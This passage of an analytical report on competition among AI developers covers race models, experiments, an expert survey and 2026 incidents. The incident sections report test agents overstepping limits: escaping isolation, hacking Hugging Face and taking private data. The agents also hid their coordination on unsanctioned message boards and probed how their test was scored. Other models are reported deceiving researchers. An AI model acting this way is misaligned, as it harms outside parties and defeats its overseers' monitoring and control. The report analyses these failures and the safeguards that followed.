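Audits without a speed limit do not slow the race. Gan applies the model to the Joint Commitment of September 2026, which provides for audits but does not restrict how fast companies develop. If audits led every company to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, racing companies would put the remaining 75 percent into capability research and leave nothing for customers. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent, compared with 4.1 percent under a common rule with the same safety share.

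The audits would still be worth having, since they would remove about 21 percentage points of risk. But each company would gain as much as before from arriving early, and would trade some of the added safety for speed. The same happens if safety research becomes 25 percent more productive. Risk would fall to 63 percent if the companies kept to their old speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66 percent. The model does not include how well auditors do their work.

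### Where the numbers come from

Gan's model takes the 18 months and the 75 percent as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The same example assumes that a system of outside risk assessments and government limits would cut the probability to 40 percent, and Gan uses that figure to set how much safety research achieves. Gan also assumes the 50 percent research share, and chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would settle on it. The 69 months and the 5.8 percent follow from these inputs and are not forecasts.

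Some simplifications could change the results a great deal. Each company chooses one research share for the whole period and cannot react if a rival pulls ahead. Income from customers does not affect its decision. Computing power keeps doubling at the same rate even if capability research has almost stopped, although companies without better models to sell might struggle to pay for it. The danger also ends when the period does, but in reality it would continue if the resulting AI were hard to control.

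If the period lasts less than about 13 months at full speed, no strength of contest makes the companies settle on putting 50 percent of their computing power into research. Each month of exposure is then so dangerous that hurrying through the period avoids more risk. The companies still race, and if the contest keeps its original strength and the period lasts 9 or 12 months at full speed, they put 95 percent into research.

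The calibration also fails if the full-speed probability of catastrophe is below about 11.8 percent, because impatience and the hazard externality are then enough to push companies past 50 percent without any contest. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites report medians of 5 to 10 percent. Gan argues, reasonably, that the probability should be higher for a full-speed race than for the future in general, but many researchers might still choose a number outside the range where the calibration works.

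If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, and the contest explains an average of 44 percent of the gap instead of 65 percent. In all the cases that Gan reports in detail, companies move faster than they would under a common rule. The size of the difference and the contest's share of it are far less certain.

### Rivals that watch and respond

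*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than the companies' top speed. Only when the more capable company gets ahead of safety knowledge is there a risk of a disaster, which can end both companies' profits for good. The companies can race, or they can choose pacing, which means limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up.

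Suppose safety advances at half the companies' top speed. Each unit of progress raises a company's own profit growth by 2 and lowers its rival's by 1. If both race, each makes an extra half-unit of progress per period, which adds 0.5 to its profit growth after allowing for the rival's progress. When the effective hazard of racing is below 0.5 per period, both companies find that growth worth the risk, and permanent pacing cannot last. When the hazard is above 1, constant racing is no longer stable, because a leader does better by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

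When the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both stable. Both companies would prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then has to race again, ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had never slowed. If the rival also paces, both gain. Each can help sustain mutual pacing by threatening to race forever if the other stops.

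Faster safety research makes pacing easier. In the same example, if safety advanced at 90 percent of top speed, the cutoffs would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2, because the companies would gain less from racing. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a company loses only its own profits in a disaster. If it cared about the harm to others, it would accept pacing at a lower hazard.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a company's progress becomes visible only when it releases a model, it can speed up in secret and gain a lasting lead before its rival responds. When the hazard is in the middle range, pacing can survive only if the delay before the rival can see the speed-up is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that this delay could be shortened by embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff. The mathematical model's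 time units do not correspond to months, so it cannot be used to judge whether the weeks Anthropic spent using Mythos Preview internally before announcing it were too long.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, reaches a related result for companies that cannot restart once they stop. If each company quickly notices when the other has stopped, it gains almost nothing by holding out a little longer, so fast monitoring limits how far both go.

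These results seem to contradict the warning of Armstrong and colleagues that information is dangerous. The results differ because the teams in their model choose only once. Knowing that a rival is close makes a team more reckless, and the other teams cannot respond later. Frontier developers release one AI model after another and adjust to what their rivals do, so the newer mathematical models seem closer to present conditions. The older model could become more relevant if a single breakthrough decided the race before anyone could respond.

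Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues add a reason why companies might race even when they expect to lose by it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would lose 100 in a catastrophe, which has a 10 percent chance of happening whoever builds the AI. If a rival builds it, the company expects to lose 10. If the company builds it, it earns 5, which reduces its expected loss to 5. The company therefore prefers winning to letting the rival win, even though it expects a loss either way. In their model, companies race at an expected loss once there are enough of them in the market. This could explain why some executives warn about AI while building it as fast as they can, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind everyone. Tan's *The Suicide Region* examines the same puzzle for the United States and China, which are accelerating even though standard investment theory predicts delay under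 such uncertainty.

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, too, companies shift resources from safety to speed when there are more of them. Giving each company more resources always brings the technology sooner, but its effect on risk depends on the number of companies. When there are only a few, they can put extra resources into safety as well as speed, so a limit on computing power could do harm. UChicago Harris reports that the economists also see merit in a publicly supported project that puts safety first, which could encourage private companies to be more careful.

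### Why competition need not erode safety

Companies in most industries compete without seriously harming their customers. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all at OpenAI at the time, list the usual reasons in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. Customers avoid products they think are unsafe, or pay less for them. Accidents damage a company's reputation, lead to lawsuits and invite stricter regulation. The people who run and work for companies also care about not harming others, which a model based on profit leaves out. Askell and colleagues call the assumption that companies care only about profit a kind of worst case, and warn that treating companies this way can help make it true.

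The race models also tend to assume that arriving first is valuable. But a late entrant can learn from the leader's research, see what customers want and wait until the law is clearer. If these advantages are large, speed is worth less. In Gan's model, when an early arrival improves a company's odds half as strongly as in the baseline, the research share falls from 50 to 8 percent and the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent. The race may also have no finish line, but companies that must constantly stay ahead of one another still have a reason to hurry, especially if the gap between them is small.

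Customers are a better safeguard against unreliable products than against catastrophe. A bank that buys an AI system will notice if it loses money, and can switch to another supplier. It loses nothing directly when another user gets help with a biological weapon, and it could not easily have judged that risk before buying the system. Askell and colleagues argue more generally that buyers cannot assess complex models well, and that companies tend to invest too little in preventing harm to people who are not their customers.

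Liability could reach those outsiders by making a company pay for the harm it causes. A perfect liability rule would resemble Gan's experiment without the hazard externality, in which the probability fell from 75 to 33 percent even though the companies still competed for the prize. But a company cannot pay more than it is worth, and a catastrophe could cost far more, so the threat of damages would cover only part of the risk.

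Askell and colleagues name five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate. Each has a counterpart in the models.

| Condition | Meaning | Counterpart in the models |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Companies expect one another to cooperate | Expectations decide between racing and pacing in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh |
| Shared upside | All gain a lot if all cooperate | The joint gain from Gan's common rule |
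| Low exposure | A company that cooperates alone loses little | Not met when Gan's restrained company loses almost any chance of the prize |
| Low advantage | A company gains little by exploiting others' restraint | A weak contest, or rivals who soon notice |
| Shared downside | All lose a lot if none cooperates | A high common hazard |

Differences in exposure help explain why companies find it easier to share jailbreaks than to hold back a finished model. Embedded evaluators could build trust and reduce the advantage of cheating, but they would not compensate a company that paused while others went ahead.

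High shared risk is the condition that developers can least control, and it helps sustain a shared pace only if they believe the risk is high. Most of these models assume that every company knows the true hazard. Real developers have to estimate it, and Anthropic has struggled to determine even whether its own models cross its thresholds. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that wrongly believed the hazard was below the lower cutoff would see no reason to keep to a shared pace, and its more worried rival could not restore that pace by slowing down alone.

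## Race experiments and expert surveys

In most of these models, companies work out what serves them best and then do it, but people may not. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* by paying people to race in a game developed from Han's earlier models.

### The game and one short race

Two strangers, paired online, each ran an imaginary company in a race for "technological supremacy". The task instructions did not mention AI. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time, then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half.

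Players who chose Unsafe also earned more straight away. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after each round from the fifth onwards. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and players who tied split the prize.

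At the end, only the winner, or both players if they tied, risked a "setback" that wiped out everything the player had earned. Its probability was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Suppose the maximum risk is 60 percent and the race ends after five rounds. If players A and B choose Safe every time, they tie and earn 55 units each. If A plays Unsafe in the first round and Safe after that, while B always plays Safe, A finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. A's risk is a fifth of the maximum, or 12 percent, so A earns about 94 units on average, and B gets 4.6.

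But B can see A's opening move and may respond with an Unsafe move in round two. The players then tie again, each with a 12 percent risk and an expected return of about 49 units. Responding is much better for B than finishing second, but both players end up worse off than if neither had chosen Unsafe.

Over an average race of nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 units each at the 10 percent level, 27 at 60 percent and 7 at 90 percent.

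### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance, and the data did not support those predictions. The researchers expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 56.4 percent of the time at the higher risk and 55.8 percent at the lower one. A sample of this size could have missed a true difference of five or six percentage points, but probably not a large one.

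They also expected a person's general taste for risk to matter. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70. The choice did not predict how often that person later chose Unsafe.

The researchers added the group with a 10 percent maximum after seeing how people played. Its members chose Unsafe more often, 64 percent of the time. The groups played on different dates and differed in makeup, which makes this comparison less reliable. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group and 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The differences between risk levels are not statistically significant in regressions that adjust for nationality and other traits.

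The more interesting findings come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers ran after their predictions had failed. They recruited 471 people, and the main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was whether the rival had just made one.

In the fullest regression, among players whose own last move was Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.83 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one (coefficient 0.607). For example, a player with a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe after a rival's Safe move would have about a 65 percent chance after an Unsafe one. The uncertainty is wide, with a 95 percent interval for the odds ratio from roughly 1.3 to 2.7.

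The estimate also depends on the statistical model. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a type of model that allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout the race. With that type of model, the odds ratio is only about 1.33 and narrowly misses the usual standard of significance. Part of the larger figure may therefore come from lasting differences between pairs rather than from players reacting to each other's latest move.

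The evidence on falling behind is weaker still, although the paper takes its title from this idea. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step a player was behind was associated with about 1.34 times the odds of choosing Unsafe. This result is barely significant, and it is not significant if the regression omits the player's first move. When the player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate is reversed, with lower odds of Unsafe for players further behind. One difficulty is that Unsafe moves put players ahead, so the leaders include many who were reckless from the start.

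The response to rivals is the more likely of the two to hold up, since people in other repeated games also tend to copy their opponent's last move. Copying could spread restraint as well as carelessness, because a Safe move makes a Safe reply more likely.

### From two players to frontier developers

The biggest mismatch between the game and AI is that a setback in the game hurts only the player who took the risk, while the harm from an AI catastrophe is shared. This shared harm is the hazard externality in Gan's model.

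Suppose each player in the sample race also has 200 units of savings, and a setback to either player destroys both players' savings. A's single Unsafe move now costs A an expected 24 units of savings, still less than the 39 units A gains by winning instead of tying. It also costs B an expected 24 units, which A has no financial reason to consider.

Shared harm would also remove the safe option. In the experiment, a nervous player can choose Safe every time, finish second and keep a small but certain sum, whereas a careful AI developer is still exposed to whatever its rivals build. If harm were shared in the game, caution would protect players less, which might make them more reckless. But some would hold back because strangers could suffer. The experiment cannot show which effect would be stronger.

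The stakes were also tiny. Players received a £2 fee for about 20 minutes, plus £2 per hundred units, and could not lose their own money. An executive deciding whether to delay a model may have billions of dollars and a career at stake, and possibly a legal case. Executives also decide in groups, with lawyers and safety staff who can object. This could make a company more careful than a lone player with two minutes to choose, or it could let each person assume that someone else is responsible for safety.

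Players could not talk, sign a contract or appeal to a regulator. Communication usually helps people cooperate in games of this kind. It also helped somewhat in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025), in which groups of five language models had to maintain a shared system. With discussion, 81 percent of the groups survived, compared with 71 percent without it. The models spent more on the shared system when they could talk, but very rarely discussed the harmful cards they were playing. Frontier developers can also talk, so a useful experiment would let players make a binding agreement on the harmful moves.

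In one respect, the game made cooperation easier than it is for AI companies, because players saw their rival's last move, progress and accumulated risk after every round. A developer may not learn that a rival has cut its testing until long after the release. Fudenberg and Koh found that such secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares how seven language models and the human players played the game. The team, which includes Fernández Domingos and Han, recalculated the human coefficients from the same data and got almost exactly the same values. This confirms the arithmetic but does not replicate the finding.

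| Player | Unsafe choices at 10% maximum risk | At 60% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People, from round two | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The other two models were more cautious on average. In the first five rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22 percent of the time and Claude Opus 5 33 percent, compared with 56 percent for people. But the average for Opus 5 is misleading because it chose Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest.

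GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but it did not play like a person. In a program trained to predict a player's next choice, the rival's last move carried 48 percent of the weight for people and 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. Pham and colleagues also found eleven common patterns in players' first five rounds, which covered about 87 percent of the players. People used all eleven, Opus 5 used only two, and about half of GPT-5.4-nano's races fitted none.

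When the researchers' instructions described the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very averse to them, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured risk preference had almost no relationship with play. A researcher who used language models as stand-ins for executives could therefore get nearly any answer by rewording the description.

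It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. Pham and colleagues tested this only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, older model outside the group of seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent. Larger models such as Opus 5 would very probably do better, but nobody asked them the same questions.

The extension to three, four and five companies used just two small OpenAI models, in 180 races. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it between 83 and 87 percent of the time. These results do not show the steady rise in risk with more competitors that many mathematical models predict, but they are not a fair test of that prediction because adding companies also changed the payoffs. When all companies chose Safe,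 each earned a third of a unit per round with three companies, earned nothing with four, and lost a fifth of a unit with five.

The study is therefore very weak evidence about real companies. It shows how particular models respond to particular prompts in a game without shared harm, negotiation or regulation. It would be more relevant if companies let such models make decisions about safety and speed, but the wording of the models' instructions might still matter more than the competition.

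### What 272 experts thought

Experts can consider things the game leaves out, such as harm to the public and the politics of regulation. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which panellists answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then change their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

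The researchers invited people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional referrals, asked panellists to nominate colleagues, and let others volunteer. Each expert needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. Of the 826 people invited directly or through colleagues, 163 took part, about 79 percent of them from Europe or North America. The sample was not random, and people worried about AI were probably more likely to answer.

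Panellists rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 68 of them rated competitive dynamics. They gave it a severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They also estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, first if organisations carried on as usual and then if organisations made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risk.

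| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

A catastrophe here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or something comparably serious. A cyberattack that killed nobody but caused losses above $100 billion would count, so the percentages are not estimates of human extinction. They also shouldn't be added together, because the risks overlap. If a company rushed out a model and someone used it to build a weapon, the same disaster could belong in three rows of the table and be counted three times.

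The fall from 16.6 to 7 percent suggests the panel thought competition was among the more manageable dangers. One expert argued that developers could ease the race with "a little bit of coordination", for example by policing one another through a mutual insurer they set up. Another expected firms to release models even when they knew serious harm was probable, as car and chemical companies had done with their products. Saeri and colleagues left "pragmatic" efforts largely undefined, so optimists and pessimists may have had different policies in mind.

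Competition looked less urgent to the panel as a whole. When all the experts could choose three top concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics was not among the five they picked most often. Those were, in order, weapons and cyberattacks (27 percent), power centralisation, disinformation, the loss of a shared reality and dangerous capabilities. People who study races may understand the danger better than their colleagues, or they may have chosen the subject because it already worried them.

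For nearly all the risks, the panel held general-purpose AI developers and governance bodies, such as governments and regulators, most responsible for acting. It judged users and the wider public most vulnerable. The experts rated developers only moderately to highly vulnerable, which fits the idea that much of the harm falls on outsiders. Competition can weaken both responsible groups. It penalises developers for caution, and one expert warned that it also leads companies to lobby harder for deregulation.

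The experts agreed most at the extremes. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as consensus if, among other conditions, at least 90 percent of answers fell within one point of the median. The panel reached consensus on 81 percent of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings but only 14 percent of the "moderately vulnerable" ones. When rating severity, the experts differed sharply over how likely the worst outcomes were. More data could settle some disputes about who is exposed to harm, but who ought to prevent it is partly a moral question.

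The survey supports the broad worry about competition more than the mechanism in the experiment. Its definition of competitive dynamics included "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems", so the experts were rating how bad that effect would be. Their answers are not independent evidence that competition causes it. They also answered before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and before Mythos Preview existed, and might give different numbers now.

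Only nine panellists said they worked for a frontier AI company. Many more insiders have since expressed a view, including the 1,386 employees who signed a July 2026 statement on pacing that Fudenberg and Koh cite. But signing a statement is much easier than delaying a release, and neither a survey nor a statement can show what a company will do when a rival is about to launch.

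## Incidents and release decisions under competition

Frontier developers made many release decisions in 2025 and 2026 with rivals close behind, and in July 2026 OpenAI lost control of some of its models during a test. These cases involved real deadlines and far more money than the race experiments. But a company usually has several reasons for what it does, and it is easy to blame competition for mistakes a monopolist would also have made.

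### How fast the models and the rules changed

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, it estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) then reported that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had reached 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released no more than ten weeks earlier. At the earlier rate, a five-point rise would have taken more than four months.

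The gaps between flagship releases changed less. Anthropic followed Claude Opus 4 with Opus 4.1 after 75 days in 2025, and Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 after 69 days in 2026. Google sped up more noticeably. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). But a company can give a new name to a small improvement, so the index is a better guide to speed than the number of launches.

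| Change | From | To | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 | 1 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 69 days |
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | September 2026 | By 17 November 2026 | At most 11 weeks |
| Anthropic's safety framework, version 2.2 to 3.0 | May 2025 | February 2026 | 9 months |
| EU duties on developers to the power to fine them | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 months |
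| Seoul promise of a framework to 12 of 20 signatories having one | May 2024 | December 2025 | 19 months |

The shared rules took much longer to change than the models did. Evaluations can also be too slow, as Anthropic found with its laboratory trial in biology.

But a good rule doesn't have to change with every model. A requirement to monitor all agents during tests would have suited the models of May 2026 as well as those of November. (An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools.) Rules become outdated sooner if they depend on a particular test or on the amount of computing power used in training. A single company can also change its own rules quickly when it wants to. OpenAI rewrote its monitoring requirements within about five weeks of the accident that exposed their weakness.

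### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report, both published on 26 August, trace the problem to May.

On 12 May, an agent in a training run could not find a file it needed and left a note for other agents in an internal store of software packages. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart, but others found notes there and began using the store to exchange messages. Some also reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed signs of both problems in late May.

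A security tool raised an alarm on 27 June. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the activity to a hacking test and saw that the agents were using a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the store crashed. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, when the leaders in charge of the response still did not know about the message board or why it mattered.

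Agents built a new message board the next day. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the computers that run Hugging Face's live service, where they obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, 68 days after the first note, which is almost exactly as long as Anthropic took to go from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2.

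OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spend six days at the company examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the new message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Agents often recognised that the attack lay outside their task and took part anyway. Others refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

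Much of this seems to have started with impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, because they had already worked out the answers but expected the scorer to check how they got them. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

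### What failed and what OpenAI changed

The test environment was supposed to be isolated, but the agents found flaws in its software that neither OpenAI nor the supplier knew about. OpenAI had also left out some of the protections it gives customers because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. When it later ran the same kind of test with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases.

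The lack of monitoring is harder to excuse. OpenAI already had a system that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, and used it on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version it had in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had done most of the damage. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold a month later. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, uses tools during reinforcement learning or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm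 a false alarm within 30 minutes.

These are substantial changes, and OpenAI said they came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". The delays did not keep OpenAI out of the market for long. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September and two more models later that month.

OpenAI's safety framework might have required stronger protection before the attack. It calls for safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical threshold, and outside critics told Fortune (2026) that the research model appeared to have reached that threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI did not directly answer Fortune's questions about this. If the critics are right, OpenAI failed to apply its framework in time.

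### Whether competition caused the lapse

The most direct evidence of pressure is a set of e-mails seen by The New York Times. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carried the story, reports that two employees told top executives months before the attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. OpenAI responded that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems, according to an automated summary in The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

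The employees' e-mails had warned about the same kind of safeguard that was missing in July, but they do not prove that the rush to release a model caused the attack. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so it had no launch date of its own. As the newspaper describes them, the e-mails also mention a deadline but not a rival. A company with no competitors would still set launch dates to please customers or investors.

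After DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would bring some releases forward (Fortune, 2025). In 2024 the Sun Journal carried a report that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressed to rush tests of GPT-4 Omni to meet a May launch, and that the company had invited staff to a party for the model before testing began. Together these cases make it plausible that competition leads developers to launch earlier and that earlier launches leave less time for safety tests, but neither case documents both steps.

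Joshua Saxe, the technology chief of an AI security company, blamed competition more directly. He said OpenAI's security was what one would expect from a laboratory that had grown very fast and cared more about beating its rivals than about protecting its systems, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese account of the New York Times story. His opinion is informed, but he was judging the company from outside.

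Some of OpenAI's security problems predate the current race. Staff were raising concerns before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Commercial rivalry was much weaker then. Hugging Face, which was not competing to build the most capable model, also had weaknesses. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists among the company's repairs a better alarm system that contacts someone within minutes on any day of the week.

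The failure to pass on the warnings of May and June looks like ordinary error. One group saw something odd, but the information did not reach the group that handled the emergency. This also happens in hospitals and government departments. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Even if the newspaper is right, a change in July cannot explain why the company missed warnings in May and June.

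Competition probably had more to do with the lack of monitoring. OpenAI has since said it is putting significantly more computing power into monitoring, and a company in a race would rather use that power for training or customers. Gan's model describes the same trade-off. But in its blog post, OpenAI names neither a deadline nor a rival as a cause, and METR could not check whether competition played a part, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's own investigation and planned repairs.

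### Similar incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere

There is less reason to blame competition for Anthropic's four incidents. The company traced the first three it disclosed to a configuration error, and nothing in its account suggests that a launch date caused the error. Either haste or poor training might make such a mistake more likely.

Mythos 5 also went beyond the intended scope in tests by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute has no product to sell and no competitors, though it may have felt some pressure to finish before a release. This suggests that the models' persistence would be a problem for careful testers too.

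METR documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. This is probably partly because the race leads every company to cut corners, and partly because similar training methods produce models with similar faults. Even if the companies competed less, they would still have to solve the technical problem.

### Companies that held back

Competition does not always determine whether a developer releases a model. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, although its framework did not require it to. The company probably lost some sales as a result, and the decision is the clearest case of voluntary restraint by a leading developer.

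The restraint also required less sacrifice than it seems. Anthropic could still offer the model to selected partners, use it internally and gain attention for having built it. If no rival had a model as good at hacking, waiting a few months put little of Anthropic's lead at risk. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, too, a team with a large lead can be careful without giving up much of its advantage. Restraint would be harder if a rival were about to release an equally capable model without safeguards.

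In a more crowded market, OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to a Wall Street Journal report repeated in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but in internal tests the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. By then the attack on Hugging Face had damaged OpenAI's reputation and set off a political debate, so another accident could have harmed the company more than a delay. Competition can therefore favour caution when customers and officials are watching.

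| Withheld model | Next model from the same company | Model from a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Fable 5, by 25 June: less than three months | GPT-5.6, by 23 July: less than four months |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, by 17 November: at most seven weeks after the planned month began | Fable 5.2, on 9 November: at most six weeks |

The models in each row are not exactly equivalent. With Fable 5, Anthropic made a similar underlying model generally available in less than three months, but with stricter safeguards meant to keep its most dangerous abilities from the public. GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack on Hugging Face suggests that it was also good at hacking when OpenAI reduced its safeguards, but does not prove that it matched Mythos Preview.

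The rival's release might have come even sooner without the US government. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that officials asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer. The wide release followed weeks of talks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026). Because the government requested this delay, it is evidence of what a government can obtain from a company rather than of the company's own restraint.

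Moonshot, a Chinese developer, deliberately weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it by removing material on cyberattacks from its training. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, doubling the number of tasks it failed, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). But its predecessor had scored 33 percent, so Kimi K3.1 Pro kept more than four-fifths of the improvement.

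Moonshot's method suits an open-weight model better than a filter would. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove a filter, but to restore missing knowledge they would have to train the model again on hacking material, which a skilled group could still do. Moonshot also seems to have lost little commercially, since Kimi K3.1 Pro led open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's overall index in early December. The company gave up a skill that most of its customers would seldom need, which is easier than giving up general ability.

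### How much time restraint can buy

A company that withholds a dangerous model delays public access to the model's abilities until someone else offers them. The delay lasts longer if rivals also use effective safeguards, but it ends permanently when someone releases a comparable open-weight model.

Open-weight models were six to seven months behind in hacking ability in mid-October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). The gap is smaller for general ability. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December.

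Six or seven months after Mythos Preview's announcement would be October or November 2026. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, which fits that estimate but does not show that the two models are equally good at hacking. The typical gap may be too short for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic later described as a one-time jump. But a rival's poorly protected model could have ended the delay after three or four months, well before an equivalent open-weight model appeared.

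The value of six months depends on the danger. Software companies can use the time to fix flaws, and each fix protects against every later attacker who would have used that flaw. Anthropic's selected partners were supposed to use Mythos Preview for this. Six months helps much less against a new pathogen if the defence is a vaccine that researchers still have to develop, test and manufacture. Six months is also only half the time that passed between the EU's duties taking effect and the EU gaining the power to fine developers for breaking them.

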